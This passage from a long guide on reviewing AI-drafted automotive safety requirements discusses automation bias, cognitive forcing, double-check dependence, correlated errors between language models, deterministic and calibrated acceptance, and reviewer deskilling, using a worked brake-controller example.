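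Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians influenced the AI. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it received the case and the answer in the same message. In a sample of cases, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen the physician's answer. Newer models may follow the instruction better, but the engineer can easily keep their list out of the prompt and compare it with the AI's list afterwards, instead of asking the AI to criticise it.

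In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated what would happen if people and AI always judged separately. They used more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 earlier datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. If the person and the AI agreed, their answer stood. If they disagreed, a second person who had seen neither answer decided. In all 10 datasets, this method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

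For a safety review, though, the breakdown matters more than the average. Separate judgements improved accuracy by about 10 points when the AI was right but reduced it by about 12 when the AI was wrong. The average improved because the AI was right 77% of the time. People who had already formed a correct view rejected contrary advice from the AI in 80% of cases. The second person sided against the AI in only 47%, often because the same cases misled both.

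Since 97% of the brake company's requirements are already correct, it needs a method that is better at catching the other 3% and gains little from one that is better at accepting correct drafts. Separate judgements can still help it notice disagreements, but a majority vote is a poor way to settle them when the specification contains the answer.

### Cognitive forcing

In psychology, a cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer, such as writing their own answer first. The best-known test of the idea with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and was right about three-quarters of the time.

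Some people saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to commit to an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the recommendation. These are the shares of people who picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

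Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI misled them, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer writing an answer over waiting. Participants found the forcing versions more complex to use.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The methods did particularly badly with people who don't much enjoy hard thinking, who may include some of a company's reviewers.

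In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to reviewing an AI draft. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and documents based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, and another considered what would happen if an important step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

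People prompted to examine assumptions spotted errors significantly more often than those prompted to consider changes. But none of the groups with prompts was significantly more accurate than the group without them. The assumptions group scored higher than the group with no prompts in the raw results, but lower once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The study is weak support for adding such questions to a review form. Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it had no clear effect on accuracy, so a company shouldn't judge its review form by asking reviewers whether they like it.

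Questions about assumptions are still worth trying as a way to find omissions. An engineer who has to write down what the incomplete sensor requirement assumes might write "if there is a signal, the signal is correct", which could easily lead them to think of a frozen sensor. In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the assumptions and participants picked out the genuine ones. For safety requirements, it would be better for the engineer to write the assumptions, because the model may repeat its own omissions.

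Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises placing such interruptions where people are most likely to accept without thinking, since each one uses up some of the reviewers' patience. Jarmak bases this on a study of 20 programmers, who checked AI suggestions superficially when they thought they already knew what to do, and compared alternatives more carefully when they were exploring. An engineer reviewing the fortieth requirement about wheel-speed sensors probably also thinks they already know what to do. The advice is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it on requirements.

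### Checklists and reading perspectives

A checklist reminds reviewers of things they already know but might not think of at the time. The brake company could make NASA's general question about error detection more specific by asking about a signal that is missing, out of range, delayed, intermittent or frozen. With that question, reviewers would almost always catch the example's omission, but someone has to know about frozen sensors to put them on the list.

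Another method is to give each reviewer a particular job. One engineer might sketch tests for the requirements, and another might trace what happens after each component fails. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had graduate students look for faults in requirements documents, including one for a car's cruise control. Students who followed a procedure for finding a particular class of fault found more faults overall than students with a general checklist, who did no better than students with no method.

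Some later experiments did not find the same advantage, and all of this work used documents that people had written. The advantage could plausibly carry over to AI drafts, though, because the reviewer has to produce something instead of only judging whether a sentence sounds right. For example, an engineer who sketches a test for the wheel-speed sensor has to decide what signal to feed into it, and the wording of the draft doesn't help with that.

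### Explanations and sources

Many AI tools explain their answers, but these explanations may not help a reviewer find mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so there was plenty of room for people and AI to correct each other. Working with the AI improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

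Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with answers from modern chatbots, and also tested links to sources. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and an AI's answers to them, some with an explanation, some with sources, and some with both or neither. These are the shares of people who agreed with the AI:

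| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Sources alone were the only addition that helped in both columns. Adding an explanation to the sources removed nearly all of the protection against wrong answers. Even with sources alone, about two-thirds of people accepted a wrong answer, partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time. The sources were real and relevant, which a reviewer can't take for granted.

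People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. A tool that highlighted conflicts between a requirement and its explanation might therefore be useful, although better-written explanations would contain fewer conflicts to highlight.

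*AI Watchdog* cites a group of five studies with 731 participants that helps explain these results. In those studies, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch. Jarmak draws a test from this finding. An explanation passes if it lets the reviewer check something that was impossible or too laborious to check before. For example, a reference to the exact line of the specification passes, but a fluent argument that the value should be 500 milliseconds does not.

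The same test applies to the reasons reviewers give for an approval. Jarmak points out that people can answer "Have you reviewed this?" with a tick, and recommends asking for a claim that someone can compare with the evidence. For the brake controller, the form could ask which line of the specification sets the limit and what the limit is. An engineer can still copy a line number from the draft without opening the specification, and Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text. Hardly any of this advice comes from direct tests of approval forms.

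Jarmak also cites research in which time pressure made pathologists' errors from following wrong AI advice more severe, but no more frequent. If a form adds questions and the deadline stays the same, the engineer has less time to read.

### The brake requirements with the answer written first

The two methods with the best evidence are getting the reviewer's own answer before the draft can influence it and making the draft easy to compare with its source. Neither has been convincingly tested on safety requirements. Writing out all 1,000 requirements in advance would defeat the purpose of using a language model, so the brake company needs a version of the first method that takes less work.

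Suppose the requirements cover 40 functions, such as wheel-speed sensing, with about 25 requirements each. Before opening the draft for a function, the reviewing engineer spends half an hour with the system specification and the hazard analysis. The engineer lists the conditions the requirements have to cover, including the ways each component can fail, and saves the list so that nobody can change it later. The reviewer can't be someone who has seen the draft, which rules out the engineer who prompted the model.

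A fresh session of the language model then makes its own list from the same documents, without seeing the engineer's list or the draft. The engineer compares both lists with the draft. Every condition on either list needs a matching requirement or a written reason for not having one. If the engineer wrote "sensor frozen at a plausible value", the gap in the draft shows up as an unmatched line. If neither list includes it, the omission gets through unless the engineer notices it while reading.

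Numbers need to be reviewed differently. The review software hides each time limit in the draft until the engineer has looked it up in the specification and entered it with its line number. For example, the engineer reads that the controller must release brake pressure within a certain time after a wheel locks, enters 50 milliseconds, and then sees that the model wrote 500. Whoever settles the difference has to follow the specification. This adds little time, because the engineer was supposed to open the specification anyway. Unlike an ordinary tick-box, it also makes that step harder to skip.

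The lists add 20 hours to the 100-hour review, so with 60 hours available each week, it takes two weeks instead of about 1.7. If the engineers then catch 7 of the 10 incomplete requirements instead of 5, and 18 of the 20 incorrect ones instead of 16, their overall detection rate rises from 70% to 83%, and 5 errors reach the programmers instead of 9. These gains are invented, like the rest of the example, and the real ones could be much smaller.

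If the lists alone account for the two extra omissions found, each one took 10 hours of an engineer's time to find, which is worthwhile for a fault that could otherwise reach a car. But the lists will be the first thing the team drops when the project runs late. An engineer can also read the draft first and then, in five minutes, write a list that looks much the same as one written beforehand.

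## Second reviewers, automated checks and how much credit to claim

Even if the lists work as well as in the example, 5 of the 30 wrong requirements still reach the programmers. The company has to decide how much risk reduction its safety case can claim for the review, and whether a second reviewer or an automated check would reduce the risk further. Engineers at chemical plants and nuclear power stations have long faced similar questions about people who check valves and respond to alarms, and have answered them cautiously.

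### How much credit a human check gets

Chemical plants often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which engineers list the safeguards between a fault and an accident and estimate how often each would fail when needed. A safeguard that fails one time in ten gets one "credit" and cuts the risk tenfold. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding whether an operator's response to an alarm should get one credit, or possibly more.

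A tenfold reduction is the usual limit, though not an absolute one. Guidance on control systems from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to act correctly one time in ten. It allows a rate of one in a hundred at best, and only where a site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring them. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which the Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after the fire at the Buncefield oil depot, is stricter. A site can claim no better than one in ten for an alarm and its operator together, unless the whole arrangement meets the standard for automatic safety systems, which involves a specialist assessment of the operator's role.

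In a presentation on layer of protection analysis (LOPA), HSE (2016) said it would not accept a claim for credit for an operator who relied on the control system's own sensor or had other demands on their time. The second condition would rule out many engineers who review documents.

All these figures are for operators responding to an alarm, who already know that something is wrong. A reviewer gets no alarm, so even assuming a tenfold reduction in errors is generous. For a tenfold reduction, the brake engineers would have to catch 90% of the errors, leaving only 3 of the 30. At their original detection rate of 70%, they cut errors by a factor of 3.3. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions cut errors by a factor of about 2, and the physicians who answered patient messages by about 1.5.

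The best-known figures for checking other people's work come from the nuclear industry. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Guttmann and Swain set out the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP). Analysts commonly quote the handbook as giving a 10% chance that someone checking a routine task with written instructions will miss an error, and a 20% chance without them.

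Such figures are rough. According to a companion guide from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, each estimate is usually a median with an "error factor" for its uncertainty. For example, the estimated chance that an operator skips a step in a long procedure without tick-boxes is 1%, with an error factor of 3, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%. Most of the handbook's estimates also apply to actions that follow rules, such as looking up a time limit, rather than to tasks like thinking of a frozen sensor. A miss rate of 20% is therefore reasonable for a worked example, but it is not evidence of how much the brake engineers would miss.

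### Why two reviewers are not twice as good

Suppose one engineer reads all 1,000 requirements and misses 20% of the errors, which leaves 6. A second engineer with the same miss rate then reads the same requirements. If the two engineers' misses are independent, the second will miss 20% of those 6, leaving 1.2 errors on average.

However, a competent engineer has already missed those 6 errors, and the second engineer may miss them for the same reasons. THERP allows for this with five levels of dependence. Idaho National Laboratory's *Introduction to ATHEANA*, training material on human error, includes the formulas in a worksheet for a related method called SPAR-H. In the table, P is the second engineer's ordinary miss rate.

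| Dependence | Chance of missing an error the first engineer missed | If P is 20% | Errors left out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 20% | 1.2 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 24% | 1.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 31% | 1.9 |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 60% | 3.6 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 6 |

The formula for moderate dependence is equivalent to assuming that the second engineer automatically repeats the first one's miss in one case out of seven and judges afresh in the other six. Under high dependence, the second engineer automatically repeats it half the time. Analysts use these fractions by convention, and nobody derived them from watching people review requirements.

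In this example, reducing the dependence between the two engineers prevents more errors than training the second one. Under high dependence, even a second engineer who never missed an error when reviewing alone would still miss half of what the first one missed. Training the second engineer until their own miss rate falls from 20% to 10% reduces the errors left only from 3.6 to 3.3. Reducing the dependence from high to moderate, without that training, cuts them from 3.6 to 1.9.

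Each additional reviewer finds fewer errors than the one before. Under the SPAR-H worksheet, analysts must treat a third checker as at least moderately dependent and a fourth as at least highly dependent. If the second engineer is moderately dependent too, and each full reading takes 100 hours, the second reading finds about 4 more errors, at 24 hours each. The third reading takes 77 hours per error found, and the fourth more than 400. With 60 hours of review time a week, the company would struggle to provide even a second reading.

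### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Two engineers who work completely separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose each engineer misses 2 of the 20 incorrect requirements and 4 of the 10 incomplete ones, which is still 6 out of 30, or 20%. On average, both will miss 0.2 of the incorrect requirements (10% of 10% of 20) and 1.6 of the incomplete ones (40% of 40% of 10). The total is 1.8 errors, nearly as many as under moderate dependence, instead of the 1.2 that squaring the 20% average would predict. So a company that squares its reviewers' average miss rate will overestimate how much the second reviewer adds, even if it has kept them completely separate.

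In practice, reviewers are rarely that separate. A second engineer who can see a colleague's approval has reason to expect the requirement to be right, especially if the colleague is senior. The fuel storage guidance says operators may be reluctant to check each other, or may assume that an experienced colleague has done the job correctly. It warns that checking often reduces risk less than people expect.

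Shared reference material is harder to notice. In an example from the fuel storage guidance, someone confirms that a valve is closed but relies on the operator to point out which valve to check. If the operator points to the wrong one, the check is useless. According to the guidance, two people who work from the same faulty document can be expected to make the same mistake. Both brake engineers use the hazard analysis, so if it doesn't mention frozen sensors, both may fail to look for a requirement that covers them.

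The checking procedure itself can also miss omissions. At a fuel depot, a check may happen only after the operator completes a task, so if the operator forgets to open a valve, nobody checks it. Review software that sends each requirement to a second engineer has the same weakness, because it can't send a requirement that nobody wrote.

The other problem is diffusion of responsibility, where each person takes less care because someone else is also checking. If the first brake engineer relaxes and misses 30% of the errors instead of 20%, 2.8 errors remain after a moderately dependent second engineer's review, instead of 1.9. That is still better than the 6 left by one careful reviewer, but the company loses some of the benefit of paying for a second review.

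Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, summarises a study in which Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses carried out more than 90% of mandatory double checks, but that only about 1% of administrations had an independent one. The researchers found no significant link between mandatory double checking and medication errors. This provides little evidence about whether independent checks work, since there were hardly any to study, but it's a good reason not to accept a second signature as proof of an independent check.

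Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) lists deference to authority and diffusion of responsibility among the causes of failed checks. It also warns that a checker who already has an answer in mind may just confirm it. The remedy is for both people to work separately and compare conclusions only after finishing.

The brake company can do this fairly easily by giving the second engineer a clean copy of the draft, without the first engineer's name, marks or corrections, and having both save their findings before they see each other's. Separate records would also help the company estimate how many errors both engineers missed. The second engineer could start from records of sensor failures in older cars instead of the specification, so that the two checks differ in substance. An engineer from another project would be better still. The SPAR-H worksheet rates tasks as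 completely dependent when the same crew does them close together in time and place. Even when a different crew does them at a different time, it rates dependence as low instead of zero.

Under the fuel storage guidance, analysts should explain in writing why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. If they can't, or are in doubt, they should claim no risk reduction for the check. The brake company could explain this convincingly for a mistyped time limit, but for a frozen sensor, having two engineers would not explain why the second would notice what the first had missed.

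### AI as the second reviewer

A language model can reread all 1,000 requirements in minutes and compare requirement 900 with the specification as readily as requirement 9. It doesn't get bored or defer to a senior colleague. This makes it an attractive second check for a company that can't spare another 100 hours. Even a mediocre check will catch some errors that a tired engineer missed.

Many software companies already use AI this way, though often with little separation between author and reviewer. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents had written. The survey also found that 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch the errors the tool missed, which are in the code it did not flag.

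*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of whether language models make the same mistakes, suggests that a different model is a less independent reviewer than it seems. The study compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

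Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, which makes buying the two best models on the market a less promising solution. Part of the pattern may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

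The brake company can't put the 60% figure directly into the dependence formulas. The figure measures how often models agree when both are wrong, but the company needs to know how often the reviewing model misses an error that the engineer and the drafting model also missed. The figure also comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from safety requirements.

In a test closer to reviewing, the same study by Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. Some graders gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. The grader also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. A weaker model reviewing the brake requirements could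 therefore approve an omission it would have made itself and raise false alarms about sound requirements.

Having the drafting model check its own work is the weakest arrangement, because the model is likely to overlook whatever it left out the first time. It could still catch slips, such as a miscopied number, so the extra pass is probably worth running. But the fuel storage guidance normally treats operators' self-checks as part of their basic reliability and gives them no separate credit. By the same reasoning, the effect of self-review should be counted in the drafting model's error rate.

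Tan also does not treat agreement between models as a guarantee. It can be a useful signal, but only after someone has measured how often agreed answers are right. The brake company could measure this on old projects whose errors it already knows, and could use a reviewing model from a different developer with different source documents.

As with the drafts, the brake engineers should record their own decisions before they see the model's findings. Otherwise, a result of "no problems found" could make their review worse. The same risk applies to NVIDIA's requirements reviewer.

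### When another mechanism should do the checking

A second check is sometimes the wrong way to reduce errors in AI drafts. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service gives hospitals similar advice about medicines, saying that a check may not always be the best way to make their use safer. In a framework for engineering work, Tan divides the work into small units and asks what should justify accepting each result.

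| Arrangement | When it fits | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | A program can test the result against an approved, precise version of the requirement | Everything that passes meets that version, if the program is sound |
| Statistically calibrated acceptance | Similar work recurs, and experts have judged a sample of it | The error rate among accepted results stays below a limit, with a stated level of confidence |
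| Human judgement | No such check exists, or a named person has to decide | An authorised person made or accepted the decision |
| Established tool | A validated tool already does the job and AI would add nothing | The established tool produced the result |
| No AI | AI can't usefully contribute, or the rules forbid it | No AI output went into the result |

Tan doesn't rank these, because they provide different kinds of guarantees. But when AI drafts something that could go into the product, the procedure is to use a deterministic check if there is one, calibrated acceptance if there isn't, and a human reviewer's decision only if neither is available. Many companies start with the reviewer instead.

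A deterministic check gives the same answer every time, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how good the AI is. A bad model fails the check more often. In an extreme example from mathematics, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People didn't have to read the proof, only to make sure that the computer had checked the right statement.

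In engineering, the hardest part of automating a check is often translating the requirement into a rule that a program can enforce. The brake company can have a program enforce "release pressure within 50 milliseconds", but to write a rule for "covers every way a sensor can fail", it must first list those ways. Tan therefore treats this translation as a separate task, which someone has to review. A manager's approval doesn't prove that the rule captures everything the requirement means.

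Calibrated acceptance suits work that is too varied for a precise check but comes in large quantities. The company would have a program score each AI draft, accept those above a threshold and send the rest to an engineer. To set the threshold, the company needs reliable judgements on a sample. Tan calculates that if the threshold is fixed in advance, 299 accepted items with no errors would show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of accepted items are wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 items with no errors.

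Estimating the error rate from a sample would be difficult for the brake requirements. The engineers who judge the sample have to do better than an ordinary review, because any omissions they overlook will make the error rate look lower than it is. The result also applies only to one version of the model and one kind of work, so the company would have to repeat the exercise after each update.

### The wing-spar case

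Tan tested the framework on part of an aircraft wing, a tapered aluminium spar with holes and stiffeners, and divided the analysis into 17 units. Only one unit, the program that generates the spar's geometry, could accept AI output through an automatic check. Six units used established tools, and the other ten relied on human judgement, with AI providing drafts or advice.

Before the run, Tan tried the automatic checker on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged versions of a correct program, and it judged them all correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote the program without access to the checker or the correct version, and its program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. If the model had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program and put it through the same checks. As Tan acknowledges, one success does not show how often the model would succeed.

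Engineers calculate stress by dividing a part into a mesh of small pieces, and if a finer mesh gives a very different answer, they can't yet trust the result. On the finer mesh, the highest stress that counted under Tan's rules was 246.5 megapascals, about half of the 469 at which the metal would yield. A reviewer in a hurry would probably have passed it. But the coarser mesh had given 182.6, a difference of far more than the 5% Tan allowed, so the software withheld a pass and referred the stress criteria to human judgement.

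The cause was a gap in the approved rule. Tan had expected misleading stress peaks where the spar was clamped and had excluded that area, but another appeared at the opposite end, where the load was applied. Like the frozen sensor, this was a case nobody had thought of when writing the rule. It came to light because the rule also required the two meshes to agree. Tan could easily have excluded the second area too and reported a pass, but instead recorded the gap and left the rule unchanged.

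The study is a single run by the framework's inventor, who also approved the criteria and made the final judgements. It shows that a team can set up such a process, but not that the process catches more errors than ordinary review.

### Dividing up the brake review

The brake company could use the same approach instead of paying for a second full reading. Suppose 15 of the 20 incorrect requirements contain a wrong number, and a short program catches all 15 by comparing them with the specification. One engineer reads everything and misses 4 of the 10 incomplete requirements and 10% of the other 5 incorrect ones, an average of 0.5.

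A second engineer then spends an hour on each of the 40 functions, looking only for omissions. This engineer would normally miss 40% of omissions, but both engineers use the same hazard analysis, so moderate dependence is a fairer assumption. With the formula, the miss rate rises to 49%, and about 1.9 incomplete requirements remain, bringing the total to 2.4 errors. Under the same assumptions, a full second reading without the program would also leave 2.4 errors, but it would take 100 hours instead of 40.

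That is a twelvefold reduction from the original 30, which looks better than the customary limit for a human check. But it combines a fortyfold reduction in incorrect requirements, mostly due to the program, with only a fivefold reduction in incomplete ones. The safety case should give the two figures separately, because a program that compares numbers does not protect a driver whose wheel-speed sensor has frozen. The company should claim no credit for any failure that is also missing from the hazard analysis unless it can explain how one of the engineers would think of it.

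## Keeping reviewers competent and accountable

The brake company's plan depends on an engineer who can study a function for an hour and think of what its requirements leave out. Engineers probably learn this by writing requirements themselves and discovering later, perhaps on a test track, what they forgot. If a language model writes all the requirements, experienced reviewers lose that practice and new ones never get it.

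Gan and Gan cite research showing that people lose skills they don't use, and that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation, for example, retain the physical skills of flying by hand better than the mental ones. Reviewing requirements is nearly all mental work. Complacency also leads to missed errors, but a complacent engineer can find the frozen sensor by slowing down and concentrating. That won't help an engineer who has forgotten how sensors fail.

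### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off others, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to it performed without it.

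In the three months before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

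With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than before they had any AI. This figure is hard to interpret because the doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may turn their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part for them. They considered this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work with the AI off. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs proper trials.

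Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

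This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Brake engineers who review AI drafts every week are, like the Polish doctors, still using AI, so even a temporary loss would affect them for as long as the company used the model.

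Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. That study is enough reason for a company to check how its reviewers do without AI, but it doesn't show how much skill a brake engineer would lose.

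### Skills that never form

There is better evidence about people who are learning something new, because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

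The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and those without AI did better at every level of experience.

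The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill closest to review. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
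| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find errors or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so perhaps the more curious programmers would have learned more anyway. But the results suggest that a company doesn't have to ban AI to train reviewers. A junior brake engineer could ask the model how wheel-speed sensors fail and then write the requirements alone, but may learn very little about finding mistakes if the model keeps finding them on request.

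The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over a year of work. The experiment also used an older chatbot that people had to prompt. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents, which need less input.

A company can't easily tell from finished work which of its engineers are learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and linked them to supervised contests that forbid AI. Yao argues that a programmer who uses AI to support practice can produce the same work as one who uses it to avoid practice. The results are consistent with the supervised contests letting in the first kind of programmer and keeping out the second. Similarly, two brake engineers with equally good records of AI-assisted review might perform very differently without the AI.

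### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan's model gives a reason even a careful organisation might let its reviewers' skills fade. The organisation has an automated checker that sometimes goes out of service, and reviewers whose skills decline unless it pays for practice or training. It spends the amount that minimises the total cost of that training and of missed errors.

The model uses signal detection theory, like the earlier calculation for the brake engineers. Gan and Gan treat the square of the distance between the bell curves for correct and wrong work as a sum:

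distance² = basic evidence + human skill + checker's contribution

In the illustration, the basic evidence that anyone could use is worth 0.25, and the false alarm rate is always 5%. A weaker checker contributes 2.25 and a stronger one 16. The table compares the two organisations after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption. All the figures are outputs of the model, not measurements.

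| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Human skill | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Detection rate with the checker | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Detection rate when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection rate five periods later | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| Detection rate ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The formula shows why the second organisation stops practising. With the weaker checker, people with no special skill would find 47% of the errors, and a skill of 5.12 would raise that to 87%. With the stronger checker, they would find 99.1%, and the same skill would raise that only to 99.9%. Practice costs as much as before but prevents far fewer errors, so the organisation keeps only a little cheap training. When the checker fails, the organisation loses the 16 that the checker contributed and has almost nothing else to catch errors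 with.

Nobody in this model is careless, and the organisation pays for all the harm its missed errors cause. Its choice makes sense on average, because over a long period that includes interruptions it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weaker checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation. If a failure during an interruption could kill someone, the average is the wrong thing to minimise. Gan and Gan calculate that requiring a detection rate of at least 50% at all times would raise the second organisation's costs by about 15%.

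The result holds only if the checker replaces human skill. But some tools make expert judgement more valuable, and training may preserve skills that routine work no longer maintains. The model also covers only failures that somebody notices. If the brake company's program for comparing time limits crashed, everyone would know. But if the carmaker moved some limits into a table the program couldn't read, the program might pass the requirements anyway, and nobody would think to start retraining.

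### How much skill to hold in reserve

A plan to retrain people after a checker fails doesn't protect the work they review in the meantime. Gan and Gan give a simple rule for the skill an organisation needs at the start:

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share of skill that survives each period)^(periods until training counts − 1)

Suppose the required skill level is 1, people lose 10% of their skill per period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation has to get through four rounds of decisions before the training helps, with three losses of skill between them, so it needs to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. Its skill then falls to 1.23 in the second round, 1.11 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If it started at exactly 1, its skill would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 in those rounds.

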